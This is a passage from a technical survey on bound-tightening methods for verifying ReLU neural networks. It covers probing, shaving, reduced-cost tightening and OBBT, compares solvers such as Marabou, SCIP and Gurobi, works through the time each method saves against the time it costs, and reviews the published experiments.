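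Bestuzheva and colleagues report that SCIP learns these inequalities at the root and propagates them during the search. Solving a new LP at a later node could give a tighter bound but would take far longer than propagation. Gleixner and Weltge found in *Learning and Propagating Lagrangian Variable Bounds for Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programming* that the inequalities reduced both the number of search nodes and the solving time.

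### Probing and shaving

Probing temporarily fixes a 0–1 variable and propagates the consequences. Suppose δ is 0 or 1, v lies in [0, 10], and the constraints are v ≥ 6 − 5δ and v ≤ 4 + 3δ. Ordinary propagation gives 1 ≤ v ≤ 7 and then stops without fixing δ. If the solver tries δ = 0, the constraints require v ≥ 6 and v ≤ 4, which is impossible, so δ must be 1. Iterative propagation in Marabou is probing applied to ReLU phases, with a short solver run in place of plain propagation.

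A trial that doesn't fail can still give an implication. If δ = 0 forces a variable w to equal some value t, then w ≤ t + (u − t)δ holds in every solution, where u is the upper bound of w. For example, the neuron q = a − 1 from the section on dependencies has q⁺ in [0, 1]. If a is inactive, q⁺ is 0, so q⁺ ≤ δ_a. A solver can add this inequality to the LP before the search has fixed either phase.

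For continuous variables, the corresponding method is shaving. The solver assumes that a variable lies in one part of its interval and removes that part if propagation finds a contradiction. Puranik and Sahinidis cite a recommendation that each part be a tenth of the interval.

In the running query, c ≥ 0.5, the solver could assume that x1 lies in [0.8, 1]. Then p⁺ is at least 1.8, so a⁺ + b⁺ must be at least 2.3. Since neither can exceed 2, both are at least 0.3 and both ReLUs are active. A few more rounds of the row rules lead to a contradiction, so x1 is at most 0.8. After 14 such slices, the remaining interval is narrower than 0.5, and propagation refutes it. Shaving proves the query UNSAT without a case split, but it takes 14 trials, whereas two splits would be enough.

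### Reduced-cost tightening

Reduced-cost tightening needs only an LP that the solver has already solved. Suppose a minimization has relaxed optimum L and the best known solution has value U. If a variable v is at its upper bound u in the relaxed solution, its reduced cost λ > 0 is the rate at which lowering v raises the LP's lower bound on the objective. Any solution at least as good as the known one must therefore satisfy

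v ≥ u − (U − L)/λ.

A similar formula limits how far a variable can rise above its lower bound.

In the running example, after a split makes a active, the relaxation gives c ≤ (x1 + x2)/2, which has a maximum of 1 at (1, 1). The query requires c ≥ 0.5, so the expression can fall at most 0.5 below this maximum. Each input has a reduced cost of 1/2 and can therefore fall by at most 0.5/0.5 = 1, which gives x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ 0. Backward analysis obtained the same input bounds in this branch by solving repeated LPs, whereas here both come from one LP. The row for b then reduces its range from [−2, 2] to [−1, 1].

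If a variable is not at a bound in the relaxed solution, the solver can temporarily fix it at one and solve the LP again. Doing this for every variable at each bound would again require solving 2n LPs, so solvers mostly do it at the root or for selected variables. *Mixed-Integer Program Sensitivity Analysis via Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2026) applies reduced-cost tightening to continuous variables at the nodes of a search tree, then combines the results into bounds that hold for every optimal solution.

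### How often general solvers run OBBT

*Bound tightening in lifted formulations* (2025) says that solvers usually run FBBT at every node and OBBT only at the root or at specific nodes. Couenne runs OBBT at every node down to a chosen depth. Below that depth, the probability of running it halves with each level.

Solvers also restrict which variables they tighten. By default, SCIP applies OBBT only to non-binary variables in nonlinear constraints. The big-M encoding of a ReLU network has only linear constraints, so a verifier that uses SCIP with default settings to solve it gets no OBBT.

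The commercial solvers Gurobi and Xpress let users set how much bound tightening to do. Gurobi's *OBBT* parameter has levels from 0 to 3, and its documentation describes the automatic default as "rather moderate". The lowest active level of *GLOBALPRESOLVEOBBT* in FICO Xpress covers roughly the square root of the number of variables. That would be about 25 of the 610 variables in an ACAS Xu encoding, whereas LP tightening in a verifier considers every unfixed ReLU among the network's 300. Only the highest level in Xpress covers all variables, and the default is again automatic.

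Even so, bound tightening as a whole is important to these solvers. Puranik and Sahinidis ran BARON, Couenne and SCIP on 1,740 problems with and without all their domain reduction methods, and all three were much slower without them. On the problems with only continuous variables, BARON still found good solutions without these methods but often could not prove them optimal. This resembles verification, where tighter bounds help more with UNSAT answers than with finding counterexamples. Puranik and Sahinidis switched off all the methods together, so their results do not show how much OBBT contributes.

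### ReLU networks inside larger programs

Besides verification, the same MILP encoding of a network can be used to find the output range of each ReLU or to embed a trained network in a larger decision problem (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025, *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*). Other parts of that problem can restrict the network's outputs as well as its inputs.

In *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*, Grimstad and Andersson (2019) studied how much such output bounds can improve tightening. They compared six procedures that all start from interval bounds. Five work through the network once from input to output, and the sixth repeats that pass.

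Their first test used ten randomly initialized networks with three inputs, hidden layers of 20, 20 and 10 neurons, and one output. They first required the output to lie in [−1, 1], then narrowed this to exactly 0. The last two columns add up the average interval width in each layer:

| Program for each neuron | Can use output bounds | Width, output in [−1, 1] | Width, output = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
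| Intervals from the previous layer | no | 3.66 | 3.66 |
| LP over the whole network | yes | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| The same LP, repeated passes | yes | 1.94 | 1.91 |
| MILP over earlier layers | no | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| The same MILP, with later layers relaxed | yes | 1.26 | 1.24 |
| MILP over the whole network | yes | 1.26 | 0.95 |

The output constraint helped substantially only in the full MILP, where it reduced the total width by 24%. Relaxing the later layers eliminated nearly all of this reduction.

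Grimstad and Andersson explain why propagating an output bound backwards through a single row is so weak. Tightening the bound on the row's result improves the bound on a term only if the result's bound moves by more than the combined widths of all the other terms. For n terms of equal width, the new bound must cut off more than 1 − 1/n of the result's range, which is 99% for 100 terms. In the running example, c has three terms of width 2 and a lower bound of −2, so its lower bound must rise by more than 4, to above 2, before the row tightens any term. This is why the row rules could refute thresholds above 2 but tightened nothing at 2 or below.

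Grimstad and Andersson's LP results look less promising than those of Wu's team, whose backward LPs proved many queries that forward analysis could not. Two differences may explain this. Wu's algorithm works from the output back towards the input, so it can tighten each layer using the bounds just found for the next one. Many of the team's queries were also UNSAT, whereas Grimstad and Andersson's random networks could presumably all produce the required output.

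In a second test, they trained networks to approximate random quadratic functions of one to six variables. They then minimized the output of one network while requiring a second network's output to equal a constant. Each MILP for a bound had one second, and each problem had 600 seconds in total. The cells give the average total time in seconds, followed by the number of problems solved out of five:

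| Source of the bounds | 3 inputs | 4 inputs | 5 inputs | 6 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.5 (5) | 3.6 (5) | 204 (4) | 433 (2) |
| LP | 0.5 (5) | 1.7 (5) | 144 (4) | 393 (2) |
| LP, repeated | 1.0 (5) | 2.2 (5) | 141 (4) | 307 (3) |
| MILP, earlier layers | 4.0 (5) | 8.9 (5) | 109 (5) | 274 (5) |
| MILP, later layers relaxed | 17.7 (5) | 33.3 (5) | 199 (5) | 463 (3) |
| MILP, whole network | 36.9 (5) | 84.8 (5) | 320 (5) | 542 (3) |

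Intervals were fastest for the smallest problems, LPs were fastest for four inputs, and MILPs over the earlier layers were fastest for five and six. With six inputs, these smaller MILPs also gave the tightest bounds, because the larger programs were further from their optimum when they reached the one-second limit.

The last test was a practical problem: routing the flow from eight oil wells through two pipelines to maximize production. Ten ReLU networks modelled the physics, and the complete program had 536 binary variables. The pressure at the platform was known, which fixed the output of both pipeline networks to a single value. Grimstad and Andersson built one version with shallow networks and one with deeper networks that had the same number of ReLUs. Each MILP for a bound had 60 seconds, and the final program had an hour. The gap is the remaining difference between the best solution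 found and the upper limit on production:

| Source of the bounds | Shallow: bounds (s) | Shallow: final program | Deep: bounds (s) | Deep: final program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.3 | 7.5% gap | 0.3 | no solution |
| LP | 1.3 | 4.7% gap | 1.4 | no solution |
| LP, repeated | 2.5 | 4.7% gap | 11 | no solution |
| MILP, earlier layers | 19 | solved in 2,383 s | 220 | no solution |
| MILP, later layers relaxed | 115 | 15.5% gap | 274 | no solution |
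| MILP, whole network | 613 | solved in 20 s | 3,543 | solved in 57 s |

The output constraint made a much larger difference here than on the random networks. For the deep pipeline networks, MILPs over the earlier layers gave a total width of 2.45, while MILPs over the whole network gave 0.68. With no time limit on the MILPs, computing the bounds for the deep version took 10,161 seconds and solving the final program took 5. Spending that long on the bounds could be worthwhile for an operator who solves the problem repeatedly, as long as the changes between runs do not invalidate them.

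Each version is a single problem, so chance may have affected the results. In the shallow version, relaxing the later layers gave tighter bounds than leaving them out, yet the final program did much worse. Grimstad and Andersson also found that about 100 hidden neurons per network was the practical limit for the deep architectures.

### What verifiers have adopted

Verifiers already use the main bound-tightening and deduction methods from constraint and integer programming. Reluplex and Marabou use rows to propagate bounds, and Marabou can also run LPs and MILPs for individual neurons. Grimstad and Andersson note that earlier work on ReLU networks had used both interval bounds and per-neuron MILPs. Iterative propagation is a form of probing, and Venus adds implications between neuron phases as cuts.

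Learning from closed branches also has a precedent in integer programming, where it is called conflict analysis. Puranik and Sahinidis point out that this is harder than in a SAT solver, because a branch may close through an infeasible LP rather than a chain of logical deductions. The same problem arises in PICID, which solves it by tracing the LP's proof of infeasibility back to the splits.

Verifiers use reduced-cost tightening in a different form. Back-substitution produces a linear bound on the output, and each input's coefficient in that bound acts as its reduced cost. BernBRS uses such a bound to exclude inputs that cannot satisfy the output constraint, and *Clip-and-Verify* also uses linear constraints to shrink the input domain. Both date from 2025 or later, whereas the optimization papers that Puranik and Sahinidis cite for reduced-cost tightening are from the 1990s.

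Lagrangian variable bounds and LP-based filtering seem to be little used. Neither is among the seven network-level analyses that Wu and colleagues list for Marabou 2.0, which uses sampling instead to rule out LPs. DeepPoly produces inequalities of the same form as Lagrangian variable bounds, such as c ≥ −x1 − 1, but Marabou passes only the resulting lower bound, −2, to the search. If it kept the inequality and later derived x1 ≤ 0.5, it could raise the lower bound on c to −1.5 without another pass through the network. The saving may be small for DeepPoly, which Marabou reruns at each new search state anyway, but could be larger for PMNR, which runs only before the first split.

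## What tightening saves and what it costs

Every method described so far adds time to a search state, or to preprocessing, so that the solver can visit fewer states. Whether this makes the solver faster depends on how many states the method eliminates and how long the solver would have spent on them.

### The break-even condition

Let N0 be the number of search states the solver visits without a given tightening method, and N1 the number with it. Let t be the time the solver spends on a state without the method, and s the time the method adds. (In this section s and t are times, not the auxiliary variables for b and p.) The method saves time if

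N0·t > N1·(t + s),

which is the same as N1/N0 < t/(t + s). A method that adds 10% to the time per state has to eliminate about 9% of the states to break even. One that doubles the time has to eliminate half of them, and one that makes each state ten times slower has to eliminate 90%.

If the method runs only once, before the search, and takes time S in total, the condition becomes S < (N0 − N1)·t.

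A faster solver makes tightening harder to justify. If s = t, the method has to halve the number of states to break even. If a better simplex engine then halves t, the method has to reduce the number of states to a third of the original.

The condition treats s and t as constants, but both change during a search. Fixing ReLUs makes the remaining linear problems smaller, which lowers t. Tighter bounds can also change which ReLU the solver splits on next, so N1 could be larger than N0.

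### Counting states in the running example

With k case splits, a search tree has 2k + 1 states. Because DeepPoly's upper bound on c stays at 1 after a split on a, a solver using DeepPoly alone needs three splits, which makes seven states, four of them leaves. The last column below gives the largest s, as a multiple of t, at which each method would still beat DeepPoly alone:

| Added to DeepPoly | Splits | States | Largest s |
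|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 7 | – |
| Row and ReLU rules | 2 | 5 | 0.4t |
| Repeated LPs with the output constraint | 1 | 3 | 1.33t |
| MILP for the upper bound on c | 0 | 1 | 6t |

The MILP needs only one state, but solving it also requires a search. Plain branch and bound solves one LP at the root, two after branching on a, and four after branching on b, which is as many LPs as the verifier's original search had states. If each of these seven LPs takes as long as one of the verifier's search states, then s = 7t and the MILP is slower than the search it replaces.

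Moving the search can still help. A commercial MILP solver may process its nodes much faster than the verifier processes its own, in which case s falls below 6t. The verifier can also reuse the bound c ≤ 0 to answer every later query about y on this input region, whereas the search with DeepPoly only shows that y stays below 0.5.

### What Reluplex's times imply

The oldest evidence that tightening reduces search is a 2017 observation by Katz and colleagues that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often eliminated all the others. Their results table also gives an estimate of t. For the first ACAS Xu property, Reluplex made 1,522,384 splits in 394,517 seconds on the 41 networks it finished, or about 0.26 seconds per split. Each split creates two states, so a state took about 0.13 seconds, or somewhat more if conflict analysis skipped some of them. Most of the other properties took between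 0.23 and 0.54 seconds per split.

These times already include Reluplex's own row tightening. Suppose the solver had also run LP tightening at every state. An ACAS Xu network needs up to 500 LPs at the root, and fewer further down, where the search has fixed more ReLUs. Katz's team did not run such LPs, so the times per LP in this table are assumptions. The cells show the share of states that the LPs would have to eliminate to break even:

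| Time per LP | 500 LPs per state | 100 LPs per state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 28% | 7% |
| 1 ms | 79% | 44% |
| 10 ms | 97% | 89% |

If the LPs run only at the root, 500 of them take 5 seconds even at 10 ms each, which is as long as Reluplex spent on about 39 states. The average search for this property had about 74,000 states, so the LPs would only have to eliminate one state in 2,000 to make up for the time they take.

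The same table shows why the number of ReLUs a method fixes is a poor measure of how much it reduces the search. Fixing a ReLU at the root roughly halves the tree if the search would have split on that ReLU along every path. However, the deepest path for this property contained 47 splits on average, in networks with 300 ReLUs, so each path left most ReLUs unsplit. Fixing a ReLU that would not have been split helps only indirectly, by tightening the relaxation.

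### Updating bounds without a full pass

According to *Clip-and-Verify*, verifiers based on bound propagation usually compute the hidden neurons' bounds once, at the start, and afterwards tighten only the output bounds. Hidden neurons can outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude, so updating all their bounds after every split takes more time than it saves.

*Clip-and-Verify* reduces s instead. It keeps the linear expressions that bound propagation computed for each neuron. After a split, it uses the new linear constraints to shrink the input box, then evaluates the stored expressions over the smaller box. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this takes 0.3 seconds per state, while propagating the bounds again takes 10 seconds. If the other work at each state takes little time, propagating again would be faster overall only if it left less than about 3%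 as many states as *Clip-and-Verify* does.

A slower version uses the dual to optimize each neuron's bound directly under the new constraints. Its GPU procedure took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when limited to ten simplex iterations. Both had mean errors below 0.001. An LP solver can therefore be too slow for this job even if it stops long before the optimum.

The largest reported reduction in the number of subproblems, the best case among many benchmarks, is 96%. A method that achieved this on every query would save time as long as each state took less than 25 times as long to process. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the developers of α,β-CROWN report a more modest gain on queries about Lyapunov functions, which certify that a controlled system is stable. Their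 method cuts both the problem size and the total running time by over 50%. If size and time fell by about the same proportion, the method added almost nothing to the time per state.

### The computational tradeoffs study

*Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (2023) asks how much tightening is worthwhile before a MILP solver takes over. It compares three kinds of bounds:

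- **Naive bounds** use one number for a whole layer. This is the largest upper bound in the previous layer, multiplied by the largest sum of absolute weights going into any one neuron, plus the largest absolute constant.
- **Weak bounds** come from two LPs per neuron.
- **Strong bounds** come from two MILPs per neuron.

The naive bounds are much looser than ordinary interval propagation. In the running example, the largest sum of absolute weights in the first layer is 2 and the largest constant is 1, so a, b and p all get the range [−3, 3]. The ReLU on p is no longer fixed, and the next layer's weight sum of 3 gives c the range [−9, 9], whereas interval propagation gives [−2, 4]. Comparing naive and weak bounds therefore overstates what LPs add to a verifier that already uses intervals or DeepPoly.

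The team trained 96 digit classifiers on MNIST, with four architectures, two kinds of regularization (a penalty on large weights during training) at three strengths, and four levels of pruning, which removes small weights. They gave each network four CPU cores and Gurobi up to an hour for each bound. If a MILP did not finish in time, they used the sound bound Gurobi had reached.

The weak and strong bounds were usually close. The largest difference was on a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, where a weak bound was twice the corresponding strong one. The relative difference grew exponentially from layer to layer. The time limit could explain some of the similarity, since a MILP that stops early may return a bound not much tighter than the LP's. Even a small difference can matter. For example, a strong upper bound of −0.01 fixes a ReLU that a weak upper bound of 0.01 does not.

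The LPs were faster than the MILPs for every kind and strength of regularization. With L1 regularization, which pushes many weights to zero, their speed advantage was largest on deep networks. With L2 regularization, which mainly discourages large weights, it was largest on shallow ones. Stronger pruning and regularization reduced the MILPs' running time more than the LPs'.

The second experiment measured the effect on a later MILP. For one network of each architecture and one image of each digit, Gurobi looked for the perturbation that most favoured a different classification. This gave 40 problems for each kind of bound, with these results:

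- Strong bounds led to the most problems solved to optimality, followed by weak bounds and then naive ones.
- Weak bounds did better overall at bringing the gap between the best solution and the proven limit below 1%.
- On shallow networks, all three reached a gap below 1%, and naive bounds worked about as well as the others.
- On networks with two layers of 800 neurons, weak bounds beat strong ones.
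- On the deepest networks, strong bounds were best.

The team recommends weak bounds as a rule of thumb and suggests a mixed method that uses naive bounds in the first layers, LPs in the middle and MILPs in the deepest layers.

These results do not show which method is fastest overall, because the solving times leave out the time spent on tightening. The team explains that how much this time matters depends on how often the bounds are reused. In terms of the break-even condition, the team compares N0·t with N1·t and measures the time spent computing the bounds separately. The team also used Gurobi to find the worst perturbation, while a verifier only has to determine whether any perturbation changes the class. Gurobi may have settled that question long before it closed the last 1% of the gap. Each architecture had only ten problems, and the team did not repeat runs with different random seeds,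 so the surprising win for weak bounds on the wide network may be partly luck.

### LP tightening on 1,080 small networks

Plate and colleagues come closer to testing tightening on its own. They trained 1,080 networks to approximate three functions of two variables, with one to ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons. They then used Gurobi to minimize each network's output, once with interval bounds and once with LP bounds, under a 300-second time limit.

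LP tightening reduced the average width of the neurons' ranges to 54% of the interval width and raised the share of fixed ReLUs by 5.5 percentage points. On the problems that Gurobi solved both with and without LP bounds, the bounds cut the geometric mean solving time to 57% of what it was without them. But the number of solved problems hardly changed, at 912 with LP bounds and 911 without. The times are for the final program, so they appear not to include the time spent solving the LPs.

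Another of their tests shows that a speed-up on jointly solved problems can be misleading. They rescaled the weights of 360 networks without changing what the networks compute, then applied LP tightening. Solving time fell to 47% of the baseline, but Gurobi solved 299 problems instead of 303. The team suspects that a few extreme cases account for much of the average speed-up.

Training the networks with L1 regularization helped more than tightening did. The weakest regularization cut solving time to 28% and raised the number of solved problems from 151 to 287 out of 360. The strongest cut solving time to 3% and raised the number solved to 349, but strong regularization also made the networks less accurate. Tightening is still useful when a network has to be verified without retraining.

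In some experiments, MILP tightening saves more time than it takes. Grimstad and Andersson, for example, got the shortest total times for networks with five or six inputs by tightening bounds with MILPs over the earlier layers. Plate and colleagues, however, left out MILP tightening because they think it quickly takes more time than it saves.

### Marabou 2.0 against its early version

Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries from four applications, allowing each query one core, 8 GB of memory and an hour of CPU time. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Its median peak memory use was 57 MB, compared with 604 MB for the early version.

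The experiment is good evidence that the solver improved, but not that tighter bounds were the reason. The early version already had symbolic bound propagation, so the experiment did not compare tightening with no tightening. Marabou 2.0 also ran without an external solver, so it could not use LP-based or MILP-based tightening, forward-backward analysis or iterative propagation.

Several other changes affect the result. On queries where simplex takes most of the time, handling case splits as bound updates could account for a twofold speed-up even if the number of search states stayed the same. Preprocessing is also faster, and DeepSoI replaces the Reluplex procedure at each state. To isolate the effect of DeepPoly, Wu's team would have had to run Marabou 2.0 with and without it and compare the number of search states.

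### How many derived bounds a proof needs

Proofs record which bounds a finished search used. Isac and colleagues minimize proofs by first discarding every ReLU-derived bound, or lemma, that a branch's proof does not depend on.

In the running example, the ReLU rules derive four lemmas: a⁺ ≤ 2, b⁺ ≤ 2, p⁺ ≤ 2, and c ≥ 0.5, which follows from y ≥ 0.5. The weighted sum of equations that closes the branch where a and b are active contains x1, the auxiliary variables and c, but not a⁺, b⁺ or p⁺. The proof of this branch therefore needs only the lemma c ≥ 0.5.

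A second step removes lemmas that appear in the sum but aren't needed for the contradiction. If the largest possible value of the sum is −2 and one lemma contributes −1, replacing that lemma's bound with the original one leaves −1, which is still a contradiction. The algorithm drops the lemmas with the smallest contributions until dropping another would bring the largest possible value to zero or above.

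These are the average numbers of proof vectors, one for each lemma and each leaf, before and after both steps:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 18% |
| Control certificates | 163,592 | 51,284 | 31% |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 49,202 | 8,820 | 18% |
| Wine classifier with max and LeakyReLU | 55,343 | 34,853 | 63% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 31% |
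| Sentence classifiers | 55,067 | 10,119 | 18% |

The minimization cannot remove leaves, so the proportion of lemmas the proofs need is even smaller than the last column suggests. On four of the six benchmarks, finding the dependencies removed more than 60% of the vectors by itself.

A lemma the proof didn't need may still have helped the search, for example by influencing which ReLU the solver split on. The counts also cover only bounds from ReLU rules, in a version of Marabou that cannot produce proofs for DeepPoly, so they don't measure how many of DeepPoly's bounds a proof would need.

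Keeping every lemma also takes memory. On ACAS Xu, the original proof-producing version ran out of its 16 GB of memory on 57 of 180 queries. With the dependency analysis, no query ran out of memory, and the number of UNSAT answers rose from 82 to 107.

### Where the experiments fall short

Few studies change one tightening method and keep the rest of the solver the same. Shmuel and Katz did this for parts of PMNR and found that, without the joint inequalities, PMNR solved fewer queries than DeepPoly alone. The 2020 tests of iterative propagation were controlled in the same way, and the method increased the number of solved queries by about 1%. The comparison of forward-only with forward-backward bounds on Decima was also controlled. Most other comparisons are between whole tools.

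In the verification competitions, each team chooses its own settings and hardware, and a tool gets the same points for any correct answer within the time limit. Halving the running time therefore raises a tool's score only if it brings more queries under the limit.

SuperSimple, an entry in the 2026 competition, is close to an ablation of splitting. Ladner and colleagues describe it as a deliberately minimal baseline. It searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds. It never splits, so any query it proves needs only one search state. It uses the same bound propagation library as α,β-CROWN but ran on a machine without a GPU, so the difference between the two tools' results does not measure the effect of splitting alone.

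Average runtimes over solved queries can mislead. If each method's average covers all the queries it solved, a stronger method can look slower because it also solves harder queries. Averaging only over queries that every method solved removes this bias, but it also drops the queries that only the tighter bounds made solvable. Isac and colleagues average over jointly solved queries, but they also report timeouts and memory failures for most benchmarks. On ACAS Xu, the verifier was 8% to 13% slower on average with minimization, but it finished more queries, which the averages alone don't show.

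The number of search states is often missing too. Without it, readers can't tell whether a shorter running time came from visiting fewer states or from spending less time on each. Tjeng and colleagues reported the time for the bounds, the time for the final MILP and the number of nodes separately, so readers can see where a change in the total time came from.

The answer also depends on the network. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, while networks in the 2026 competition's benchmarks have from one effective input to about 1.2 million. Plate and colleagues' results for two inputs may be weak evidence about the larger networks.

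How much tightening is worthwhile also depends on the time limit. In the same competition, the limit averaged 20 seconds per query on a benchmark of sentence classifiers and an hour on one from the aerospace company Collins. Spending five minutes on tightening before the first split would make every query time out on the sentence classifiers, but could be worthwhile on the Collins benchmark.
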